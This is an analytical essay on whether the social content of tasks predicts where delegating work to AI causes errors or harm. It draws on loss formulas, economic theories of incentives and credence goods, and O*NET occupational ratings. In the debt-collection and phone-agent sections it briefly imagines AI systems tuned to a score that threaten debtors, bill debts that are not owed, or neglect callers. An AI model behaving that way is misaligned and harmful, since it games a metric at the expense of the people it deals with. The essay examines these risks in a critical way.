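# Does the Social Content of a Task Predict Where Delegating It to AI Fails or Does Harm?

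## The claim and what would test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft contracts, write software, answer customers and interview job applicants. Some of their mistakes are harmless but others seriously harm people, so anyone who delegates work to them has reason to ask which tasks are dangerous. A common view is that AI will do the most damage in tasks with high social content, meaning work that involves dealing with people, judging what is right or fair, or changing minds, and will do less in technical work such as programming or calculation.

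American public opinion leans toward the claim, but unevenly. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025. It found that 73% want AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two-thirds want it to play none in judging whether two people could fall in love, while 74% would give it at least a small role in weather forecasting. But 70% would also let it search benefit claims for fraud and 61% would let it help identify crime suspects, though both jobs involve deciding whom to suspect of wrongdoing. The survey covers where people think AI belongs and doesn't measure where it fails.

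### Tasks, delegation and social content

A task is a unit of work with an identifiable result, such as drafting a contract or interviewing an applicant. A job is a set of tasks. Delegation means letting an AI system carry out a task or make a decision, with or without a person checking the result. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation also transfers authority and responsibility, so someone has to answer for the outcome.

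Delegation differs from AI exposure, which is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. A radiologist may write a report faster with AI and still have to read the images and sign. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) calls delegation "a change of owner". For the study, two language models rated 18,796 tasks by how far an AI agent (a system that can operate software by itself) could take them over. By these ratings, agents could carry out substantial parts of 47.6% of the tasks but could finish only 2.4% without a human step. If that is roughly right, most delegation today still involves a person, and the result depends a good deal on what that person notices.

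Social content is the degree to which a task is interpersonal, normative or persuasive. The result of an interpersonal task, such as counselling, depends on responding to a particular person. A normative task, such as deciding a benefit claim, requires judging what is fair, lawful or right. A persuasive task, such as a fundraising call, aims to change what someone believes or does.

Many real tasks combine parts that have a lot of social content with parts that have little. To make a custody recommendation, an evaluator interviews the parents and the child, decides which arrangement would serve the child best, and writes a report that has to convince a judge. The evaluator also reads school records and works out travel times, which involves hardly any social content. An AI system could summarise the records perfectly but misread the child's silence in the interview, and a single grade for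 the whole task would hide both results.

Much of the research that sorts work by its content starts from the Occupational Information Network, or O\*NET, a free database of US occupations. The U.S. Department of Labor sponsors it and continually surveys workers for the data, supplemented in some cases by occupation experts. Version 31.0, released in August 2026 (O\*NET, *What's New?*, 2026), contains 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements. It rates how important, relevant and frequent the tasks are, as well as each occupation's skills, abilities, activities and working conditions. Workers or experts have supplied such data for 912 occupations. The ratings describe US work and do not measure AI performance or harm, so a study that uses them to predict where AI fails needs a separate source of data on failures.

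They also do not settle what counts as social. O\*NET OnLine's *Soft Skills Custom List* includes negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness, which match interpersonal and persuasive content fairly well. Contact with people is a poorer guide. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a résumé audit of hiring, uses one O\*NET score for interpersonal work (establishing relationships, guiding, motivating and coaching others) and a separate one for contact with coworkers and customers. Sales and office-support occupations score high on contact and lower on interpersonal work. Management scores high on both interpersonal and analytical work, which counts against treating social and technical jobs as opposites.

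The task statements also often cover several activities. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, give the example of preparing a tax return, which includes gathering documents, computing income, talking to the client and authorising the submission. They used a language model to split 19,281 O\*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks and assign each a share of the task's time. The same method could express the social content of a custody recommendation as a share of the evaluator's hours. Time is only a rough measure of how much a subtask matters, though, since ten minutes with the child may decide the case.

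Even with finer units, the share of AI applications that counts as interactive depends on where the boundary is drawn. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) sorted 13,275 AI applications by the activity they help with and placed 32% under "Interact". Transferring information, which they also file under "Think", accounts for 22 of those 32 percentage points. Without those applications, the interactive share drops to about a tenth.

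### Three claims that can come apart

"AI does most harm in social tasks" combines three claims:

- AI errs more often in social tasks.
- Its errors there cost more.
- Its errors there are harder to notice.

Any of them could be true while the others are false. An AI tutor might rarely go wrong and yet leave students with misunderstandings that surface only a year later. An AI sales assistant might make constant, obvious errors and lose only a few orders.

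Hospitals already separate these quantities when they look for weak points in their procedures. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2017) has a team list what could go wrong at each step, score each failure from 1 to 10 on how likely it is to happen, to escape detection, and to cause severe harm, and then multiply the three scores. In the toolkit's example on dispensing medicines, giving a patient a drug that a doctor has discontinued scores 10 × 5 × 5, and staff diverting narcotics scores 5 × 5 × 10. Both come to 250 because the first failure is more likely but less severe. A first dose that goes out before a pharmacist reviews the order is also more likely than the narcotics theft, but it scores only 30 because its severity is 1.

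Scores from 1 to 10 are good enough for ranking problems within a hospital. To compare tasks across fields it helps to use rates and costs. The expected loss per delegated task is

$$L = p\,[\,d \cdot r + (1-d)\cdot c\,] + v$$

Here *p* is the error rate, the share of delegated tasks in which the AI's result is wrong or unacceptable. The detection rate *d* is the share of those errors that someone notices in time to correct. Repairing a detected error causes a loss of *r*, and an uncorrected error causes a loss of *c*. Checking adds a loss of *v* whether or not there was an error.

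The figures in this example are invented. An AI gets a coding task wrong 40% of the time, and tests or reviewers catch 90% of the errors. It gets a counselling task wrong 20% of the time, but people catch only 30% of the errors. In both tasks, repairing an error carries a loss of 1, leaving it uncorrected carries a loss of 20, and checking carries no loss.

| Task (invented figures) | *p* | *d* | Calculation | *L* |
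|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20) | 1.16 |
| Counselling | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 × (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 20) | 2.86 |

The loss from the counselling task is about two and a half times that from the other task, although the AI errs half as often. An uncorrected error causes the same loss in both tasks, so the counselling loss is larger only because people catch fewer of the errors. For the two losses to match, people would have to catch about 75% of the counselling errors, or the loss from each uncorrected counselling error would have to be about 7.9 instead of 20. A benchmark that reported only error rates would wrongly rank the counselling task as the safer one.

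The formula also gives the value of checking. Compared with no checking, it saves *p·d·(c − r)* per task, which is 6.84 for coding and 1.14 for counselling. If checking had a price, a sensible manager would pay for a lot of it in coding and little in counselling, even though counselling has the larger remaining loss.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a fuller model in which the worker chooses how hard to check. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns and a growing burden on the worker, and a worker who redoes the task may also fail. The paper proves that a tiny difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can change the best choice from careful checking to no checking. The model also allows the worker and the employer to lose different amounts from a failure. In the paper's example, the worker loses 6 and the employer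 loses 12, so handing a task to AI can benefit the worker while harming the employer.

The client bears neither of those losses, yet a person who gets bad counselling bears most of the damage, so *c* has to include every loss, whoever bears it. Deciding what counts as an error also has to take everyone affected into account. A sales script that talks a pensioner into an unsuitable investment has succeeded from the seller's point of view. If only the seller's judgment counted, persuasive tasks would look safest where they were best at persuading people who should have refused.

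People make errors too, so the harm from delegation is the AI's expected loss minus that of whoever would otherwise have done the work. Huang and colleagues, for example, give their hypothetical worker a success rate of 75% and the AI one of 65%. In counselling, everyone's mistakes might be serious and hard to see, in which case a large *L* for AI would be little evidence that delegating to AI does harm.

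### Rival predictors

If a study finds larger losses in social tasks, other features of those tasks might be responsible, and each of these features also occurs in technical work.

| Rival predictor | What it changes | Technical task with a lot of it | Social task with little of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | *c* | Calculating the load on a bridge | Writing a birthday message |
| Irreversibility | *r* and *c* | Deleting a database | Drafting an email for a person to review |
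| Difficulty of checking | *d* and *v* | Open-ended scientific research | Applying a fixed age limit to a benefit claim |
| Vulnerability of the person affected | *c* and often *d* | Calculating a newborn's drug dose | Haggling with a professional buyer |
| Scale | The number of tasks that carry the loss | Updating software on a million devices | Mediating between two neighbours |

The formula leaves out the number of tasks, because *L* is the loss per task. With the invented figures above, the total loss would be 11,600 for 10,000 coding tasks and 2,860 for 1,000 counselling tasks. AI could therefore do more damage overall in non-social tasks even if the loss per task is higher for social ones.

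People who design rules for delegation have mostly used these rivals. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that should shape how one delegates it, including criticality, verifiability and reversibility, but not social content. The nearest entry is subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of preference rather than fact, and their example of a highly subjective task is designing a logo. They class sending an external email as irreversible and drafting one as reversible, though both may involve the same words and the same social content.

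European law is similar. Article 7 of the AI Act, which applies from December 2027 at the earliest, sets out what the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list. The criteria include how widely people use the system, whether a human can override it, how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether they can opt out, how vulnerable they are, and how reversible the outcome is. None of the criteria concerns whether the work is interpersonal or persuasive. Social content may still matter indirectly, because the Commission can add uses only within areas the Act already names, which include employment and the administration of justice.

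Ease of checking has the most developed theory behind it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task is falling much faster than the cost of verifying the result. Verification costs more when feedback is slow and few people have the expertise to judge, and commercial pressure then encourages companies to deploy AI without checks. Counselling fits that description, but so does a long software project with obscure edge cases. The paper's examples of easy checking are image generation and chatbots, even though a chatbot's task is conversation.

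The rival explanations are hard to separate because the factors they involve tend to occur together. In the ratings that Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño collected, a need for in-person trust, care or persuasion applies to 50.2% of professionals' work (weighted by importance and frequency), and a legal or professional need for a human to perform or sign applies to 44.8%. For clerical workers, the figures are 18.0% and 10.8%. Comparing professionals with clerks would therefore mix the effect of social content with that of legal responsibility, and probably with that of stakes as well.

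### What would support or refute the claim

The best evidence would come from pairs of tasks that differ in social content and little else. Calculating a patient's dose and persuading the same patient to take the medicine involve the same person and illness, and a mistake in either may have the same result. Deciding a benefit claim by an age limit and deciding it by whether the applicant had "good cause" for missing a deadline can involve the same sum of money. If AI performs worse on the social task in many such pairs, relative to a human doing the same work, the claim gains support. If the gap disappears once stakes, reversibility, ease of checking, vulnerability and scale are equal, social content predicted the gap only because it tends to occur with those other factors.

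With data on many tasks, a researcher can put the same question as a regression:

$$L_i = \alpha + \beta S_i + \gamma X_i + \varepsilon_i$$

*L<sub>i</sub>* is the loss on task *i* beyond what a human would have incurred, *S<sub>i</sub>* is the task's social content, *X<sub>i</sub>* is the set of rival predictors and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is the residual. The strong form of the claim requires *β* to stay clearly above zero when the rival predictors are included. Estimating a separate *β* for interpersonal, normative and persuasive content would be better still, since the three may behave differently.

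Researchers can also test each part of the claim separately. To compare error rates, they can have graders score AI and human work on social and technical tasks without knowing who produced it. To measure detection, they can plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. To measure harm, they have to follow uncorrected errors to the people affected, which is slower and which few studies attempt. A finding that AI matches humans at counselling would refute the part about error rates but not the other two.

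Even with good data, holding ease of checking constant may remove part of the effect under study, because the social content of a task may be what makes it hard to check. A counsellor's advice, for example, plays out over months in someone else's life, and there is no test suite to run on it. In that case, a *β* of zero would show that social content leads to harm by making tasks hard to check, not that it is irrelevant. A manager could still use social content as a warning sign, but someone trying to reduce the harm would do better to improve the checking.

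## Economic reasons to expect trouble in social tasks

Economists had reasons to expect machines to struggle with social tasks long before chatbots existed. The best known is that programmers can't write down all the rules for doing such tasks, but language models have made most of that argument outdated. Other theories that predate today's AI, from the economics of contracts and expert services, deal with work whose quality is hard to observe and bear more directly on harm.

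### Tasks that nobody could write rules for

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, asked which tasks a computer could take over from a worker. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, as when it monitors the temperature of a steel finishing line. Most adults find it easy to drive through city traffic or read the handwriting on a cheque, but neither task is routine in this sense. The obstacle, which Michael Polanyi described in 1966, is that people know more than they can tell. Drivers, for example, cannot explain what they do fully enough for a programmer to encode it.

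The non-routine group included medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling and managing others. Very few computer systems of the time could solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments, so Autor and colleagues expected computers to replace clerks but to help salespeople and managers by supplying them with cheap information.

Social content played no part in the argument. Repetitive customer service, such as a bank teller's, counted as routine, along with calculation and record-keeping. Persuading a customer counted as non-routine for the same reason as testing a hypothesis. A machine also did not have to copy everything a person did. Cash machines took over many of the tellers' functions without making polite conversation.

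The formal model has output *Q* depending on routine labour *R*, computers *K* and non-routine labour *N*:

$$Q = (R + K)^{1-a}N^{a}$$

In this account, computers and routine workers are interchangeable, so the wage for routine work falls with the price of computing. Cheaper routine input also makes non-routine labour more productive, and some workers move into non-routine work. US data fitted this account. Between 1970 and 1998, the average worker's job rose 11.5 percentile points on a scale of non-routine interactive work and fell 8.7 points on a scale of routine cognitive work.

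These results are about the demand for labour. The theory implied that computers would not be used for persuasion and management, so it did not predict what would happen if someone delegated such tasks anyway. At most, it suggests that a machine without the rules would make more errors, but not that those errors would do more harm or be harder to notice.

### Social skill as a cost of working together

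Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) reports that between 1980 and 2012, jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of US employment, while jobs requiring a lot of mathematics but less interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Deming explains this through teamwork. Two workers who are good at different things can both gain by trading tasks, as countries do by trading goods. But each trade loses some value because the workers have to coordinate, and social skill has the separate role of reducing that loss.

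Let *S* be the fraction of value that survives a trade between the two workers, and let *θ* measure how much their relative productivity varies from task to task. The share of tasks that they do not trade, and that each does alone, is

$$-\frac{\ln S}{\theta}$$

If *S* is two-thirds, workers keep 41% of tasks to themselves when *θ* is 1 but only 20% when *θ* is 2, because the gains from specialising are larger. Deming interprets a high *θ* as work in which many tasks have no single best approach. Social skill should therefore pay more in non-routine jobs, and his wage data show that it does.

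Deming also thought that social interaction itself was hard to automate, "at least so far", because reading other people depends on tacit knowledge. His model does not need that assumption, since it contains no social tasks, only a loss of value whenever work passes from one person to another. He suggests that one can read *S* as the probability that a worker correctly communicates what she is good at.

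Delegating to AI is a trade of this kind. A developer who gives a coding agent a vague specification can lose as much value as someone who gives a chatbot a one-sided account of a quarrel. Applied to AI, the model therefore predicts more errors on tasks that are easy to misunderstand, whatever the field. AI may also reduce the number of hand-offs between people. *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that software developers who adopted AI spent less time on project management and coordination and more on core technical work.

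### What language models changed

With language models, people no longer have to codify a task before a machine can do it. A model learns from examples of sales pitches and legal arguments, without anyone writing down what makes them persuasive. Autor and colleagues knew of pattern-recognition software, but in 2003 it could barely process ordinary speech. Whether a task is routine in their sense is now a poor guide to whether a machine can do it.

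Other parts of the theory still hold. Jobs bundle different tasks, so automating one leaves a person doing the others. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, grouped about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 categories and found that a single category takes up more than half of working time in only 2% of occupations. In their projection, language models automate information processing, and the office workers who stay spend more time dealing with customers and coordinating. This doesn't show that AI would handle customers badly, because the projection takes as given existing ratings of AI exposure, in which information processing scores highest.

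Tacit knowledge is also still a problem, but now mainly for whoever checks the work. In a routine task, the rules the machine follows also determine the right answer. Machines can now learn non-routine tasks from examples instead of rules, but this does not give anyone a test for the result. Some of these tasks are easy to check anyway. Nobody could write rules for reading a scrawled cheque, but anyone who can read can check the result in seconds. Consoling a widow is as hard to codify, and even an experienced counsellor may be unable to say afterwards whether it went well.

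The classification that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues propose fits this shift. It rates tasks on how much knowledge they need, how clear their goals are, how far they depend on other tasks and how much context they require. A task is complex if it scores high on at least three of these criteria. Social content is not one of them. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, so there is less evidence on complex tasks, where checking is likely to be hardest.

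### Rewarding the part that shows

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. A bonus for measured duties makes people work harder, but it also shifts their attention away from the unmeasured ones.

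In their example of a builder renovating a house, the owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and effort on one part leaves less for the other, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality. If work on one duty makes the other easier, as teaching basic skills does for teaching harder ones, a bonus for the measured duty does less damage and may be worth paying.

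Suppose a company has to choose between two versions of an AI phone agent, and that helping a caller is worth as much as saving 20 minutes of call time. The 20-minute figure is invented.

| | Thorough version | Quick version |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per call | 8 | 4 |
| Callers helped | 80% | 30% |
| Callers who say they are satisfied | 80% | 70% |
| True value (20 × share helped − minutes) | 8 | 2 |
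| Score on call length alone (− minutes) | −8 | −4 |
| Score with survey (20 × share satisfied − minutes) | 8 | 10 |

A company that looks only at call length chooses the quick version. Its calls take half as long, but 70% of callers get no help, compared with 20% for the thorough version. Adding a satisfaction survey doesn't change the choice, because many callers answer it before they discover their problem remains. With the survey included, the quick version scores 10 and the thorough one 8, although the thorough one is worth four times as much.

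Developers who train or select software by a score will tend to get whatever behaviour scores best, even though software does not get tired of long calls. A fixed wage is harder to apply to software. It works in the model because people will do some good work without a bonus, and a system tuned entirely to a score has no obvious equivalent to that willingness. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A company could do this by having AI handle balance enquiries and giving complaints to staff it doesn't pay by the call.

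This theory predicts more errors in the unmeasured part of a task. It also gives a reason to expect those errors to be detected less often, since the manager's figures improve while the service gets worse. Both effects depend on how measurable the work is, so factory workers on piece rates may neglect quality or the care of their machines for the same reason that the phone agent neglects callers.

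### Saving money where the contract is silent

A company that hires another company faces a related problem. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a contractor. In their model, whoever manages the service can put effort *e* into cutting costs. This saves *g(e)* but reduces the value of the service by *b(e)*, and the contract is too vague to forbid it. With effort measured in money, the best level for society satisfies

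$$g'(e) - b'(e) = 1$$

At that point, the savings from the last unit of effort equal the cost of that effort plus the damage it does. A contractor keeps the savings and bears none of the damage, so they keep adding effort until *g′(e)* = 1.

For example, let *g(e)* = 4√*e* and *b(e)* = *e*. The best effort level is 1, which saves 4, costs 1 in effort and causes 1 in damage, for a net gain of 2. The contractor instead chooses 4, which saves 8, costs 4 in effort and causes 4 in damage. The contractor therefore gains 4 and the public loses 4.

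A public manager needs the government's approval for each change and receives only part of the benefit, so public managers cut costs too little. Their incentive to improve quality is also no stronger than a contractor's, and often weaker. Hart and colleagues therefore favour contractors where cost-cutting does little damage, as in rubbish collection. They also favour contractors for weapons, where cost-cutting could do serious damage but the government can specify how a weapon must perform.

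"The Proper Scope of Government" makes a plausible case against private prisons, whose contracts left companies wide discretion over staff. One company's contract allowed it to staff an immigration detention centre with guards who had previously watched goods in warehouses. In Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. Three prisons are a tiny sample, though, and they may have recorded injuries differently.

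An AI system can play the same role as the cheap guard. A contract for a public helpline might specify opening hours and waiting times without requiring that a person answer. The contractor then saves wages by switching to AI, regardless of the effect on callers. The theory predicts that contractors will delegate more than is worthwhile, which leads to more errors.

In the model, the government can see that quality has fallen but can't prove it to a court, so the model does not predict less detection. The formula for expected loss in the previous section assumes that people correct every error they notice in time, which is too optimistic for services like this.

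The argument that contrasts prisons with weapons depends on whether an enforceable contract can specify the quality of the result, though the contrast looks like one between social and technical work. A weapon that nobody could test would raise the same problem as a prison.

### Services the buyer cannot judge

A customer can judge clothes by inspecting them and wine by drinking it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods*), but with other purchases, some buyers never find out what they got. Economists call a product or service a credence good when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, often even after the sale. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gives the example of a car repair. The car may run perfectly afterwards whether or not it needed the new part. The customer might find out by inspecting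 the old part, if they can recognise a defect.

Too little treatment is often easier to notice than too much. For example, a car that needed more work still makes a strange noise. The same is true of advice about personal life. If a chatbot wrongly encourages someone to end a friendship, that person never finds out how the friendship would have gone.

The theory mainly predicts that errors will be caught less often. It can also explain why more errors occur, because a seller who is unlikely to get caught has less reason to be careful or honest. But social content is not the cause, because the theory also applies to technical work, such as that of mechanics and computer specialists, two of the three trades in the article's title.

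The usual worry about credence goods is that an expert knows what the customer needs and cheats, but an AI system may recommend the wrong thing without its vendor knowing. Making the vendor liable would give it a reason to look for errors, but it would still need a way to recognise them.

Competition may not help much either. Hart and colleagues argue that letting people choose their provider works better for schools than for hospitals, because patients often can't tell whether a hospital has withheld care to save money. People choosing between counselling chatbots may have similar trouble judging the quality of care.

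### Debt collection and software security

The theories about quality differ from the common view most clearly on social tasks that are easy to measure and technical tasks that are not. Debt collection is highly social, since a collector has to respond to a particular person, persuade them to pay and decide who deserves more time, but the creditor can measure the result by counting the money that comes in. Software security is much less social, and success is hard to measure because a program with a security hole can run as well as one without until somebody attacks it.

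| Theory | Debt collection, for the creditor | Software security, for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask incentives | Little trouble: the reward covers the main result | Trouble: rewards for new features draw effort from security |
| Incomplete contracts | Little trouble: the contract can pay a share of the money recovered | Trouble: the contract lists features, and the supplier can save on reviewing the code |
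| Credence goods | Little trouble: the creditor sees what was paid | Trouble: the buyer cannot tell a secure program from a lucky one |

All three theories predict trouble in the technical task. The older task model would not have distinguished persuading a debtor from hunting for an unknown security hole, because both are non-routine work.

Delegating debt collection to AI is riskier for the debtor than for the creditor. An AI collector tuned to recover money may end up threatening people or billing them for debts they do not owe, because both sometimes bring in payments. Both count as successes in the creditor's figures, which don't measure how debtors are treated or whether they owed the money. These matter to debtors, so all the arguments about neglected quality apply to them. A debtor usually notices a threat but may never learn that a bill was wrong.

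Non-social work can also harm outsiders. When a company's software leaks data, the harm extends to its customers, who had no part in choosing the supplier. Debt collection may even be easier to police than data leaks, since an auditor can check recorded calls against the rules on harassment.

Two hand-picked tasks can illustrate what the theories imply, but they can't show how often social tasks are hard to measure. Occupational ratings give a rough way to estimate this. If most social tasks are hard to measure, social content could still be a useful warning sign.

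### Checking as the limit on automation

When quality is hard to see, people can still pay to check it. Two of the recent papers from the previous section, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* and the delegation model by Huang and colleagues, build on this. In both, what AI can usefully take over depends on its abilities and on how much it costs people to verify the result.

Suppose a report takes a person an hour to write. If an AI writes it in one minute and a person checks it in twenty, the total is 21 minutes. An AI that is ten times faster reduces the total only to 20.1 minutes. Further savings have to come from quicker checking, or from an error rate so low that checking a sample is enough. In counselling, a supervisor could read the transcript of a session and still not know whether the advice helped, so checking costs money and catches few errors.

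A second AI system could check every transcript at almost no cost, but it would barely raise the detection rate if both systems tend to miss the same problems.

Expensive checking can lead to two very different outcomes. A company may keep the task for people, in which case AI does no harm there, or, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* expects, it may use AI and skip the checks. The formula for expected loss helps to show when that happens. Let *s* be the share of the loss from an uncorrected error that falls on the company, and suppose that the company pays for all repairs and checks. Checking pays for the company only if

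$$p\,d\,(s\,c - r) > v$$

With the invented figures from the previous section, *c* is 20 and *r* is 1 in both tasks. Suppose that checking costs 0.5 per task and the company bears a quarter of the loss. Checking is then worth 1.44 per coding task to the company, so it checks the code. Checking is worth only 0.24 per counselling task, so the company doesn't check the counselling, even though checking would be worth 1.14 per task if the client's losses were included.

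This result doesn't depend on the subject of the work. If reviewers caught only 30% of the coding errors, the same share as in the counselling example, checking the code would be worth 0.48 to the company, and it would stop checking the code too. Experiments on human checking can measure how many errors people actually catch in each kind of work.

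## Occupational ratings of social skill and the seriousness of error

O\*NET rates jobs on social skill and on the seriousness of a worker's mistakes, which allows a rough test of whether mistakes are more serious in jobs that require more social skill. It has no direct rating of how hard a job's results are to check.

### Where the ratings come from

Eight job analysts rate the importance of 35 skills in each occupation from 1 to 5, and O\*NET publishes the average. Workers used to rate the skills, and they still answer the questions about working conditions. The *Work Context* table covers these conditions with 57 items for 911 occupations.

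Different people supply the two kinds of rating, so workers who overstate the importance of their own job cannot inflate both. But the workers who rate seriousness have no common standard, so a motorcycle mechanic and a neurologist each decide for themselves what "extremely serious" means.

O\*NET classifies six skills as social skills. The table gives their importance on the 0–100 scale that O\*NET's website uses, where 78 corresponds to 4.1 out of 5. The nurses' ratings come from O\*NET's *Registered Nurses* page, and the judges' ratings come from Virginia Career VIEW's *Judges, Magistrate Judges, and Magistrates* page, which reproduces O\*NET data.

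| Social skill | Meaning | Nurses | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social perceptiveness | Noticing how people react and understanding why | 78 | 75 |
| Coordination | Adjusting what one does to what others do | 75 | 50 |
| Service orientation | Looking for ways to help | 75 | 50 |
| Instructing | Teaching someone to do something | 56 | 50 |
| Persuasion | Getting people to change their minds or behaviour | 47 | 50 |
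| Negotiation | Bringing people together to settle differences | 44 | 56 |

Averaging the six social skills would give nurses a score of 63 and judges 55. None of the six involves deciding what is fair or lawful, which is most of what a judge does. The nearest O\*NET skill, judgment and decision making, is in another group and concerns weighing the costs and benefits of possible actions. The six skills therefore cover interpersonal and persuasive work but very little normative work.

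Three of the working-condition items relate to harm. Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, a page on a website that republishes O\*NET data, describes the most direct one. Workers rate how serious the result would usually be if they made a mistake that was "not easily correctable". Occupations average 3.03 out of 5, ranging from 1.33 for substitute teachers to 4.97 for family doctors. Since the question leaves out mistakes that are easy to fix, the rating is closest to *c* in the formula for expected loss, the loss from an uncorrected error. It doesn't measure how often mistakes happen or how many of them people catch.

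A second item covers how a worker's decisions affect other people or the employer's image, reputation or finances. It averages 3.78, according to Singulariki's *Impact of Decisions on Co-workers or Company Results*. The third measures how much responsibility the worker has for the health and safety of others, and it averages 3.28, according to Singulariki's *Health and Safety of Other Workers*.

In Singulariki's *Air Traffic Controllers*, controllers' rating for the third item, health and safety, is only 2.6, although their mistakes can kill a planeload of passengers. They were probably thinking of colleagues in the control room, perhaps because of the item's title. Their ratings for the consequence of error (4.2) and the impact of decisions (4.8) are much higher. A researcher who measured stakes by the health and safety item alone would class air traffic control as safer than the average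 job.

### A small rank correlation

The next table lists the consequence of error alongside social perceptiveness, the social skill closest to what people mean by dealing with others. Nine of the ten occupations appear in the lists of both Singulariki and Singulariki's *Social Perceptiveness*. Those lists include four kinds of nurse, but the table keeps only one. The table adds air traffic controllers because safety in their job depends on talking to people but less on reading their feelings. Tied occupations share the average of their ranks.

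| Occupation | Social perceptiveness | Consequence of error | Social rank | Error rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health counsellors | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Emergency doctors | 4.3 | 4.93 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Neurologists | 4.1 | 4.56 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Chief executives | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 7 | 12.25 |
| Critical care nurses | 4.0 | 4.85 | 5.5 | 2 | 12.25 |
| Correctional officers | 4.0 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
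| Instructional coordinators | 3.9 | 1.71 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Air traffic controllers | 3.4 | 4.2 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| University teachers of English | 3.1 | 1.61 | 9.5 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Poets and creative writers | 3.1 | 1.57 | 9.5 | 10 | 0.25 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* occupations and a difference *D* between the two ranks of each, the usual formula is

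$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum D^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 68.5}{990} \approx 0.58$$

The ties make the formula slightly inexact, but the exact figure also rounds to 0.58. Substituting another kind of nurse gives a figure between 0.54 and 0.64. At face value, this is a moderate tendency for errors to be more serious in socially demanding jobs.

The correlation should be treated with caution, because a few occupations produce most of it. Without the instructional coordinators, English teachers and poets, the correlation among the other seven is −0.09. The choice of lists also strengthens the correlation. Singulariki shows mainly the occupations at the extremes of each scale and those with the most data on AI use, so most of the jobs in the table where errors are serious are also among the most socially demanding. Operators of construction equipment (4.86 for the consequence of error), wind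 turbine technicians (4.76) and people who load tank cars, trucks and ships (4.74) are missing because none of them is in the top 40 for social perceptiveness. If all three ranked below poets on that skill, adding them would bring the correlation to about zero.

A proper test would use all of the roughly 890 occupations that have both ratings. O\*NET publishes the files for free, so a researcher would only have to match them by occupation code, rank the occupations on each measure and compute the correlation separately for each of the six social skills. This would add judges, accountants, programmers and all the sales occupations. It still wouldn't show whether social skill or something correlated with it explains the result.

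### Physical danger

Of the 25 occupations with the highest ratings for consequence of error, 14 are in health care and the other 11 involve machinery, electricity or aircraft. A mistake in any of them can quickly injure or kill someone. The 25 occupations with the lowest ratings include bartenders, door-to-door salespeople, tutors and five other kinds of teacher. Mental health counsellors, who rate highest of all occupations for social perceptiveness, are about half a point above average for consequence of error.

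Within nursing, advanced practice psychiatric nurses rate higher than critical care nurses for social perceptiveness (4.3 against 4.0) but much lower for the consequence of error (3.5 against 4.85), probably because critical care patients can die within minutes of a mistake. One comparison proves little, but comparisons within a profession are more informative than comparisons between unrelated occupations, such as doctors and poets.

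O\*NET's hazard items would be a poor way to separate social skill from danger because they measure danger to the worker. O\*NET reports that 92% of registered nurses are never exposed to hazardous equipment and 73% are never exposed to hazardous conditions. A regression that controlled for those answers would therefore count nursing as fairly safe work, even though a nurse's mistakes can harm patients.

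Some of the low ratings may also arise because workers don't see the harm their errors cause. A pharmacist may hear within hours that a patient has reacted badly to the wrong drug, but a tutor who leaves a child convinced that she can't do algebra may never hear about it. The same is true of much counselling. The ratings could therefore understate the seriousness of errors in work where the harm is hardest to notice, for example because it takes years to appear. Finding out by how much would require following the people affected.

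The lack of a common yardstick is also visible in the ratings. Motorcycle mechanics score 4.61 for seriousness of error, just above neurologists at 4.56, and ticket agents score 3.5, the same as mental health counsellors. It's hard to believe that a wrong booking usually does as much damage as a mistake with a suicidal client. Ticket agents are presumably comparing a bad mistake with other mistakes in their own job.

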